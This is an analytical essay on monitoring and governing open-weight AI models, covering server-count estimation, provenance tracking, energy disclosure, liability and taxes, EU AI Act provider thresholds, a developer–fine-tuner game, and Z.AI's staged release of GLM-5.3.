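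With numbers this large, chance alone would rarely shift the estimate by more than about 4%, and the errors that matter come from false assumptions.

**Some servers are easier to find than others.** Suppose there are really 16,000 servers. The two scans find 70% and 60% of 4,000 conspicuous ones, but only 10% and 5% of the other 12,000. They still find 4,000 and 3,000 servers in total, but now about 1,740 are on both lists, because both scans find most of the conspicuous ones. The formula gives about 6,900, less than half the true number. Servers on a port that neither scan checks don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

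**Servers come and go.** Suppose 10,000 servers are open on each of two days, but 4,000 of the first day's servers close before the second and 4,000 new ones replace them. Only 6,000 servers could appear on both lists. With the original detection rates of 40% and 30%, about 720 do, and the estimate rises to about 16,700. This exceeds both the 10,000 servers open on each day and the 14,000 open on at least one of them. A server whose internet address changes has the same effect, because it looks like one server closing and another opening.

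**The scans look for different things.** If the first scan looked only for Ollama servers and only 1,500 of the second scan's 3,000 servers run Ollama, the estimate for Ollama servers is 4,000 × 1,500 ÷ 1,200 = 5,000. Including the second scan's other servers would double the estimate to 10,000.

Several of these problems can occur together. SentinelLABS's long scan, for instance, found many short-lived hosts as well as a persistent core. In two scans made months apart, the short-lived hosts would reduce the overlap and raise the estimate, while the persistent ones would increase the overlap and lower the estimate. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

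An assessor can avoid some of this by using scans from the same day that cover the same software and ports. The groups running the scans must also share lists of addresses, since the overlap can't be calculated from published totals. They can replace each address with a code computed with a shared secret key, which lets them find matches without circulating a readable list of open servers. With a third scan, the assessor can compare the estimated totals from each pair of scans. If these differ widely, at least one assumption is wrong, although similar totals don't rule out a group of servers that all three scans missed.

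The same formula works for incidents, but two databases that both depend on the news will overlap heavily, so the estimate would probably be far too low.

### Tracking models after release

A count of servers doesn't show which ones run related models. Combining the count with a map of the model family requires provenance tests or reliable declarations of each model's parents, and neither is available for a whole hub. Casper and colleagues conclude that tracing descent across the ecosystem is desirable but not yet practical. Thousands of new models may appear each day, and current methods work poorly on merged models, models trained on another model's output, and models whose origin has been deliberately hidden.

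Comparing every pair among three million models would take about 4.5 trillion comparisons. A hub could instead track only its most important model families, for example by testing 1,000 new models a day against the 100 most popular base models, which would take 100,000 comparisons. At the error rate in the test described earlier, one false match in 2,400 unrelated pairs, about 40 matches a day would be wrong, few enough for people to check by hand.

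Casper and colleagues also discuss proof of training, in which a developer uses cryptography to prove how it trained a model without revealing the data. For example, the developer might prove that it left out a certain kind of harmful text. Generating such proofs for very large models currently takes too much computing power. Casper and colleagues also examined the documentation of 16 prominent open-weight models or model lines and found no mention of provenance methods, even simpler ones, though a developer may use a method without documenting it.

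The main reports on the subject agree that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. A participant in the NIST workshops said that "open-weight models are harder to monitor and impossible to retract," and Tse and colleagues call monitoring after release methodologically underdeveloped. These sources are not fully independent, though. The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues cites both the NIST report and Casper and colleagues, all three cite Partnership on AI, and one researcher co-wrote both the NIST report and Casper and colleagues' paper. Their shared conclusion is still plausible, because people can run a downloaded file without contacting anyone.

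### A footprint report for each derivative

Resource use is easier to monitor in one respect, because the person who trains a model usually knows what hardware they used and for how long. Raza and colleagues propose a voluntary scheme called Data and Impact Accounting, in which uploaders add a short report to the model's page. For training, the report records:

- the type and number of chips
- the hours of computing
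- the method used to estimate the footprint
- water use, or the data centre's water use per kilowatt-hour
- the carbon intensity of the electricity, or the region as a substitute
- the model's lineage

To cover running the model, the scheme adds the energy per query on standard hardware, optional usage figures from hubs and hosting companies, and details that help others predict energy use on their own machines. Measurement software would fill in much of the report automatically, and a public dashboard would total the results for each model family. The sample report marks each figure as measured or estimated. Raza and colleagues want major open-weight releases to include such reports by 2027.

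To show the need for the scheme, they cite their check of ten model cards, five for base models and five for derivatives. Only one base model and none of the derivatives disclosed energy use, while four of the base models gave carbon emissions. All ten cards named the model's lineage, but none gave water use.

Five derivatives are too few to say much about the rest. Even if 45% of all derivatives disclosed their energy use, a random sample of five would include no disclosures about 5% of the time, and this sample wasn't random. Judging by their names, three of the five are quantized versions and one is a copy of Meta's base model under another account, so at most one took much training. The check suggests that disclosure is uncommon, but it doesn't show how often people who train a derivative heavily leave out the figures.

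Raza and colleagues expect the scheme to reduce redundant computing by 15–30% if people can check whether a suitable derivative already exists before making their own. They think the reduction could reach 30–50% if reporting became a community norm. Their only support is a comparison with the reproducibility checklists used by conferences. They say these checklists led researchers to leave out fewer experimental details, but cite no study. Even if that is true, it is evidence of a change in what researchers reported, not in how many experiments they ran.

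The proposed report also leaves out what existing derivatives can do, which someone looking for a model that summarises Finnish contracts would need to know. Better descriptions and search tools might prevent more duplicate work than energy figures would.

The percentages also apply only to redundant computing, and nobody has measured how much there is. If a fifth of the computing spent on Llama derivatives were redundant, cutting that fifth by 15–50% would save about 215,000 to 716,000 GPU-hours, based on the earlier high estimate of 7.16 million GPU-hours for all derivatives. That is at most 1.5% of what Meta used to train Llama 3 and 3.1. The fields about running models may therefore be more valuable, but energy per query doesn't include the energy a chip uses while idle between queries, which can be most of what a little-used deployment consumes.

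Raza and colleagues respond to several objections, including the claim that efficiency will eventually outpace demand. They point to the rebound effect, which is a fair reason to measure the total even if the rebound is only partial.

Another objection is that data centres use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, so the effort would do more good in transport or heavy industry. Raza and colleagues answer that AI's use is growing quickly, that early changes cost less than later ones, and that water shortages can be severe locally even when the global share is small. The point about water is strong. But training derivatives is a small part of that 1.5%, so the objection is a stronger argument against tracking every derivative than against tracking data centres.

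Critics might also expect people to report inaccurately or selectively. Raza and colleagues reply that rough figures are better than none, and that anyone can check a report against the hardware and hours. This addresses inaccurate reports but not missing ones. Suppose 99 derivatives in a family each took 4 GPU-hours and reported it, while one took 70,000 and did not. The dashboard would cover 99% of the derivatives but less than 1% of the computing. It should therefore show how many large training runs are missing reports, as well as the share of models that have one.

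The most serious objection is that voluntary disclosure can't overcome the economic pressure to use more computing. Raza and colleagues cite research in which voluntary carbon disclosure had limited effect on emissions. They agree that transparency isn't enough, but argue that it can affect reputations, help people choose efficient models and make later regulation easier, as nutrition labels and fuel-economy ratings did. If the rebound is severe, they say, limits on computing may also be necessary. This is a reasonable case for collecting the data, but not for assuming that doing so will produce any particular saving.

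### What people can do with a finding

A finding reduces harm only if somebody acts on it, so anyone assessing a monitoring proposal should ask who would receive the findings and what they could do in response.

The simplest action is to warn users. If evaluators confirm that the legal model invents rulings, the hub can post a notice on the model's page and those of its declared derivatives. This reaches people who visit those pages, but not programs that fetch the file automatically. Partnership on AI notes that hubs enforce their rules through user accounts, which gives them more influence over people who upload models than over people who download them. A hub could let anyone subscribe to warnings about a model, including people who got their copy elsewhere.

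A hub or hosting company can also remove a copy. When a hosting company switches off a model, its customers lose access to that copy at once. Removing a copy from a hub only stops new downloads from that page. The hub can find identical files by comparing their hashes, but quantizing a model changes the file, so the hub needs other evidence to find modified copies.

Hubs also have milder options, such as asking the uploader to change the model or leaving it out of search results. Partnership on AI also considers reviewing documentation before each upload, but warns that this could be hard to combine with developers' incremental revisions and might turn a neutral platform into a publisher. For most models, acting on complaints and test results seems a better use of reviewers' time.

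A scan leads to a repair only if it finds the exposed server, a warning reaches the owner, and the owner acts. Suppose a scan finds 4,000 of 10,000 exposed servers. If warnings reach half of the owners and a quarter of those act, 500 servers are repaired. Adding the second scan from the earlier example raises the number of servers found to 5,800 and the number repaired to 725. With only the first scan, persuading half of the owners reached to act, instead of a quarter, would raise repairs to 1,000. The response rates are invented, but the example shows why a scanning project should record what happens after it sends warnings. Clear instructions in the owner's language may help more than another scan.

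Developers can use findings to improve the next release. They can add the invented rulings to their tests, change the training or decide to release the next model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, more people then got access through an interface, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, Z.AI could still observe use and change its plans. However, people who intend to misuse a model have good reason to wait for the weights, so seeing little misuse in the early stages doesn't prove that a full release will be safe.

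The most dependable use of monitoring may be to inform the next release, because this requires neither a complete count of deployments nor cooperation from people the developer doesn't know. A developer can learn from a few well-documented failures even if thousands of others go unseen. However, changes to the next release don't help people who keep using the old model.

Monitoring can't recall private copies. If someone keeps the legal model on a laptop and uses it offline, nobody else can observe that use, and no warning or removal will change the file. Tse and colleagues conclude that if developers discover after release that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem. For example, hubs can limit further distribution, and potential victims can fix the software that the model helps people attack.

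### Privacy and the burden on small developers

Monitoring can harm the people it observes. A hosting company's logs may contain medical questions or a client's legal problems, and many people run their own models to keep them private. A hospital would lose that privacy if every copy of a model had to report its use to the developer. Criminals would disable the reporting function, so the scheme would mostly monitor law-abiding users.

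Removing names from records doesn't always protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activities, such as those in an incident report, could help someone identify its user. Less detailed records protect people better but make cases harder to investigate. A hosting company can look for signs of abuse automatically, keep full text only for cases under investigation and publish totals for everything else. This would miss some abuse, as would reading every conversation, but it harms ordinary customers much less.

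Scan results need similar care, because a list of open servers helps attackers as much as defenders. The people running the scans can publish totals and send individual addresses only to the operators of the affected networks.

Monitoring is also harder for some contributors than for others. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that it is expensive and that they had trouble hiring qualified people. A large company can set up a monitoring team, but a student who uploads an adapter can't. Raza and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a voluntary standard can become compulsory in practice once conferences, funders or platforms expect it. They reply that rough estimates are acceptable, that their report takes less than five minutes to fill in and that shared results can save small teams from repeating expensive experiments. They also recommend introducing any requirement gradually.

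At five minutes each, reports for the 170,000 derivatives of Qwen would take about 14,000 hours, or roughly eight people working full-time for a year. Most of these derivatives are adapters, and a typical adapter may have used less than 2 kilowatt-hours. It would make more sense to ask for a full report only when someone has used more than perhaps 100 GPU-hours, and to use averages for the rest. Anyone who rents that much computing power already has a bill that lists the hours.

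The same approach works for safety. A hosting company with thousands of customers should have someone who reads abuse reports every day. For a student whose adapter has a dozen downloads, a correct parent tag and a working contact address are probably enough, and the hub can ask for more if the adapter becomes popular.

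## Deciding who should bear the costs

Warnings, repairs and tests all cost money, and so does the harm they fail to prevent. People who had no say in releasing or running the model now bear much of this cost. A government can shift some of it to those who release or run the model through legal duties, taxes or liability, or users can make their own rules.

When choosing among these, it helps to ask who can most easily prevent a particular harm and whether anyone can find them. Often the party best able to prevent the harm is not the easiest to find. Someone who strips a model's safeguards could prevent the resulting harm simply by leaving them in place, but may be known only by an anonymous account with one upload. A hub is easy to find but can only guess what people will do with a file.

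| Who | What they can prevent cheaply | Can anyone find them? |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Flaws that derivatives would inherit, dangerous material in the training data | Usually |
| Modifier | Weakened refusals, missing parent tags and licence terms | Companies yes, one-off accounts often not |
| Hub | Reused account names, further downloads of a known harmful file | Yes |
| Hosting company | Misuse by its customers, forgotten servers | Yes |
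| Deployer | Open servers, missed updates, idle machines | Often not, especially at home |

The developer should be responsible for testing a model before release. If removing a flaw at that stage costs the developer 50,000 euros, while filtering it out later would cost 1,000 operators 500 euros each, early removal is ten times cheaper. But operators should be responsible for securing their own servers, because they can set a password in minutes and the developer can't do it for them.

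The duty can also vary by model. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for releases that surpass the best closed models, and only simplified tests for those well below them. *Beyond the Binary* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) likewise proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show it is safe.

Duties on model hubs should be narrow. If a hub must pay 1,000 euros for every harmful model it keeps but nothing for every harmless one it deletes, it will delete any model it has doubts about. It makes more sense to require specific steps, such as retiring the names of closed accounts and acting on well-founded complaints.

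### What a tax can and can't reach

A tax makes people count an external cost without anyone having to decide who may run a model. In the earlier example, the thousand deployers each had a benefit of 10, a private cost of 8 and an external cost of 3. A tax of 3 raises their cost to 11, so they stay out, while someone with a benefit of 12 still goes ahead. If each copy also brings others a benefit of 2, the right tax is only 1. Each deployer's cost is then 9, so they all go ahead, as they should.

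Taxes work best for electricity. A government can collect a carbon tax from power companies, so the tax covers forgotten servers and private laptops without anyone having to find them. At 100 euros a tonne, the tax on the four-hour fine-tune described earlier would be 7 cents. For an H100 on the same grid that idles for a year with a program loaded, it would be about 47 euros, so the tax falls mainly on the machines that waste the most. A charge for water would have to vary by river basin.

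Neither charge requires energy figures for each model, although such figures would help people choose between models. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) urges the Commission to meet the Act's aims for these data.

A fee per download would be a poor substitute, because download counts don't measure use.

Taxes are also a poor way to deal with misuse, because a scam message takes about as much computing as a birthday greeting. Suppose one use in 10,000 does 5,000 euros of harm and the rest do none. The average harm is 50 cents per use, but a tax of that amount would deter many harmless users and would hardly deter a scammer who expects to make 1,000 euros.

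### Liability when the culprit is hard to find

Liability charges only those whose actions cause harm, so it suits misuse and neglect better. But it works only if the victim can find whoever is responsible and that person or company has enough money to pay.

Suppose an open server has a 1% chance each year of helping an attacker do 100,000 euros of damage, and securing it costs 300 euros. The expected damage is 1,000 euros, so the owner ought to secure it. An owner who is certain to be held liable will do so. If victims can identify the owner only one time in ten, the expected bill falls to 100 euros and leaving the server open is cheaper. A court could make up for this by multiplying the damages by ten, but an owner with savings of 20,000 euros can't pay a million, so that owner's expected bill is at most 20 euros.

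One remedy is to make a hosting company share liability if it ignores a warning about a customer's server. The company is easy to find, can pay damages, and can cut off access. This doesn't help with machines in private homes.

Deciding what the original developer should owe is harder. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility as an open question when somebody modifies a model for harmful purposes. If developers had to pay for all harm done with their weights, few could afford to release any, since they can't recall a model once claims arrive. A narrower rule would hold them liable only if they skipped reasonable tests, including tests of what the model does after somebody removes its refusals. Developers could meet that standard before release, but some victims would then get nothing from them.

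### When EU law makes a modifier a provider

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even free of charge. The European Commission's guidelines on these duties (2025) give the example of a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository. The developer is the provider, so the main duties don't fall on the repository's operator.

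Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the EU AI Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The European Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indicator of such a change. Training on the same amount of text takes more computation for a larger model, so a relative threshold treats modifiers of large and small models alike.

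Llama 3 was trained with 7.7 million GPU-hours, so the one-third threshold is about 2.57 million, assuming similar chips. A fine-tune that takes 500 GPU-hours, the maximum assumed earlier, uses one five-thousandth of that. Continuing the training of a 70-billion-parameter model on 1% more text takes about 70,000 GPU-hours, less than 3% of the threshold. Even the high estimate for all 32,000 Llama derivatives together, 7.16 million GPU-hours, is only enough to put two models above the threshold. Smaller base models have lower thresholds, but the threshold for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 is still 487,000 GPU-hours.

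The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently qualify and describes the criterion as forward-looking. If a modifier can't know or estimate how much computing was used to train the original model, a fixed threshold applies, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. If the original model was trained with just under 10²⁵ operations and isn't classed as a systemic risk, the fixed threshold is about a hundredth of the relative one. A developer who keeps the figure secret can therefore leave people who build on the model with a much lower threshold to stay under.

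A modifier who does become a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the new one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier takes on the full duties for such models.

The one-third indicator covers heavy retraining but not the removal of safeguards, which takes very little computing. Because the figure is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that removing a highly capable model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk. The Act's definition of supply also requires a commercial activity, so it may not cover a hobbyist.

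Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, unless the model has systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model qualifies for this exemption only if its licence lets anyone use, change and share it without payment. Limits based on the number of users disqualify a model, but proportionate safety terms may be allowed.

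Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act on July 27, 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, it delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months, added two banned practices and did not cancel any rules already in force. The one-third threshold comes from the guidelines. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes them as not legally binding, so the Commission can revise the threshold without a new law. The Commission says its approach may change with the technology.

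One of the new bans is relevant to the deepfake models discussed earlier. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, it covers AI systems intended to produce child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and systems that foreseeably produce such material if the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. Companies had to comply by December 2, 2026. The ban resembles the narrower liability rule above because it depends on what the provider could have foreseen and done. It is less clear how it applies to someone who publishes only weights, from which others remove the precautions.

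Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and order providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Withdrawal stops the provider from distributing the model but doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, such as Llama 3, have until August 2027 to comply.

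Enforcement of the EU AI Act has only just begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the office's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit of that size can realistically supervise a limited number of large developers, but not the makers of 170,000 Qwen derivatives.

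### A game between a developer and a fine-tuner

Exempting open models from paperwork gives developers a reason to open them. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study this incentive as a game between a developer who owns a general-purpose model and a specialist who fine-tunes it. Before the game, a regulator announces a threshold θ, which is how open a model must be, from 0 to 1, to count as open source. It also sets a penalty p, the cost of complying with the rules from which open models are exempt. The players then make three moves:

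1. They agree on δ, the developer's share of the revenue from whatever stays closed.
2. The developer chooses an openness ω, or doesn't release the model.
3. The specialist decides how much to improve the model, from performance α₀ to α₁, or doesn't adopt it.

Revenue equals final performance. The developer's payoff is

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

where p applies only if ω is below θ. Here ε is the value of a good reputation, α₀ω is the cost of preparing an open release and c is the cost of running the model. The specialist's payoff is

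(1 − δ(1 − ω))α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

Dividing by ω makes it very expensive to improve a nearly closed model. The specialist does best by choosing

α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2

so fine-tuning effort rises with openness as long as running costs are small.

Suppose α₀ = 1, δ = 0.5, ε = 0.15 and c = 0.01. A developer who keeps the model almost closed earns 0.49 before any penalty, and one who opens it to 0.2 earns 0.25. To get the developer to meet a threshold of 0.2, the penalty must therefore exceed 0.24. (Qiu and colleagues' formula for this minimum, θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁, gives 0.27, because it assumes the same final performance whether or not the model is open.)

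With a threshold of 0.5, the developer would lose 0.12 by complying, so no penalty can lead it to release an open model. It would pay a penalty below 0.49 and keep the model closed, and it would withdraw the model if the penalty were higher. This example holds the revenue split fixed. In the full game, the players can bargain to give the developer a larger share, which can make a stricter threshold workable.

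The main result is that the right policy depends on how good the base model already is. A weak model gains so much from fine-tuning that regulation can benefit both the developer and the specialist. With α₀ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and no regulation, the developer earns 0.047 and the specialist 0.049. If the developer opens the model halfway and gets all the revenue from the closed part, the formulas give 0.072 and 0.080. With a strong model, the developer already earns a lot by selling access, so regulation can at best shift money from the developer to the specialist. If regulators choose the penalty and threshold badly, both lose and the model stays closed.

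The game has only two players and measures openness on a single scale. More importantly, it assumes that more openness and better performance are generally good, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator must also consider safety. In the weak-model example, regulation makes the two players better off by 0.056 in total. If opening the model does outsiders more than 0.056 of harm and no good, society loses even though both players gain. The game is therefore useful for predicting how developers respond to a rule, but it can't show whether a model should be open.

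### The United States and China

The US federal government has a voluntary safety review for AI models but has made little about it public. MacCarthy (2026), in an August opinion piece titled *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, and considers the review "voluntary in name only" because developers who refuse may face export controls. If so, companies with closed models bear a burden that a developer can avoid by publishing the weights. This is the wrong incentive because release can't be undone.

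MacCarthy wants the same review for both kinds of model and a ban on those that fail it. The usual objection is that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, since everyone else could download the weights abroad. MacCarthy replies that people get models from hubs and run them on rented servers, and US law can reach both. He adds that governments ban many things that some criminals still obtain.

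The reply is convincing for ordinary users and large models, but weaker for small models that run on a laptop. Copies can also outlast a removal, as the 936 uploads from the deleted Hugging Face account have. A ban would do little against a determined attacker unless it came before the weights were public. MacCarthy concedes that facilities outside US jurisdiction are the real difficulty and suggests cooperating with China.

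China relies partly on guidance. According to Tse and colleagues, the *AI Safety Governance Framework* of TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, calls on developers and open-source communities to draw up shared rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities that come with a download, and specify prohibited uses. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the measures focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights rather than on the particular dangers of advanced models.

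The guidance spreads responsibility along the whole chain, which fits how people modify models. But a statement of prohibited uses protects nobody if uploaders leave it out, and most direct derivatives already lack clear terms.

### What Z.AI did before release

Developers can also take on costs that no law clearly requires of them, as Z.AI did with the staged release of GLM-5.3, announcing the model on August 14, 2026, but holding back the weights. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, explains that the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. It scored 84.5 on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, up from the previous version's 77.2 and slightly above two leading closed models. On ExploitBench, which tests exploiting them, it scored 54.4, up from 24.4.

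*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.AI launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for weaknesses, while only trusted partners had access to the model. Z.AI published the weights on August 28, after two more weeks of safety evaluation. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the licence requires a security review only for companies that have annual turnover above 10 billion dollars and offer the model to others as a service.

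The two-week delay gave defenders a head start, but an organisation that needs a month to test and install a fix would still have been exposed when the weights came out. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists Z.AI's protections as systems that screen requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so the other protections don't carry over to downloaded copies, and people who download the model can undo the training.

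The licence requires a review only for the largest hosts, which are easy to find and can afford it, so a scammer with a rented server doesn't need one. It is unclear whether a licence with this turnover limit qualifies for the open-source exemption under EU law, because the limit is partly a safety term and partly a restriction based on size. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, whatever their licence.

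A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. Concordia AI wrote its risk framework with Z.AI, so this judgement isn't fully independent, but the delay itself is documented.

### Ostrom's principles, one by one

Hosts and developers could also agree on such measures among themselves. Ostrom's eight design principles describe what lasting systems of self-government tend to have in common, and Garrido-Merchán restates them for AI. We can check these principles against a model family whose users are anonymous and whose copies nobody can recall.

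1. **Clear boundaries.** The members and the resource must be known. At Alanya the fishers were on a list, but anyone can join a model family by downloading a file, so this fails.
2. **Rules that fit local conditions, and contributions that match use.** Water charges can fit a river basin. But nobody can make anonymous users contribute to upkeep or to the work of defenders, so only half of this principle is achievable.
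3. **A say for those affected.** Users can argue about rules on a forum. People who receive scam messages or appear in deepfakes are affected most and usually have no seat there.
4. **Monitoring by members, or by people accountable to them.** This can work on a hub or a rented server, but fails for private copies.
5. **Graduated sanctions.** A hub can warn an uploader, then suspend the account, then close it. The uploader keeps every file and can open a new account, so the harshest penalty, loss of the resource, isn't available.
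6. **Cheap ways to settle disputes.** A hub can hear a complaint from a woman against someone who uploaded a model of her face. It can't do much for the victim of an unknown server, because there is nobody to summon.
7. **Freedom to organise.** Anonymity doesn't affect this one. The EU even encourages it to some extent, since providers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following an approved code of practice.
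8. **Several layers of organisation.** Hubs, hosting companies and regulators can each handle part of the problem, but there is no organised layer of ordinary users beneath them.

Boundaries and monitoring fail because users are anonymous, while sanctions fail mainly because copies are permanent. A group of twenty hosting companies would have less of both problems. Its members would know each other, could share warnings about abusive customers, and could exclude a company that ignored the warnings. Companies would also have a reason to join if abuse from one host led network operators to distrust them all. The group could govern the models its members serve, but it would need outside pressure to protect people who aren't customers.

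### The case against restricting release

Every rule described so far imposes costs, some of them on people who would never misuse a model. A compliance procedure that costs 50,000 euros adds 0.05 percent to the expenses of a company that spends 100 million euros on training, but it takes half the budget of a project with 100,000 euros. Strict rules could therefore leave the market to the largest companies. Tse and colleagues count lower barriers to entry among the main benefits of open weights. MacCarthy wants mandatory tests, but he calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea" and says that open models promote competition.

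The size of this benefit is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but that estimate covers open-source software in general, and they note that studies of open-weight models are scarce.

Research also suffers when weights are unavailable. Some studies of how a model works internally require direct access to its parameters, which an ordinary paid interface doesn't provide. A developer can meet part of this need by giving vetted researchers access without publishing the weights, but the developer then decides who qualifies and may be slow to admit its critics.

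Giving researchers private access to a closed model, however generous, does not help users who need to run or adapt a model themselves. A hospital that must keep records on its own premises needs the model's weights, as does a clinic without a reliable internet connection. Speakers of a small language may have to adapt a model themselves because no large company considers it worthwhile. Security teams can run an open model on their own machines during an attack, without depending on a foreign company that might change its terms or cut them off.

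A rule that charges developers for harm but gives them no credit for benefits to others can prevent releases that would benefit society overall. Suppose releasing a model is worth 10 to its developer and costs 8, while other people gain 50 and lose 30. Society's net gain is 60 − 38 = 22. If the developer has to pay the full 30 in damages, its costs rise to 38, so it keeps the model closed. A government could avoid this by paying for part of the testing or by limiting the damages owed by developers who tested properly. It would then need another way to compensate the people who lose the 30, such as a public fund, because the 50 in benefits may go to other people.
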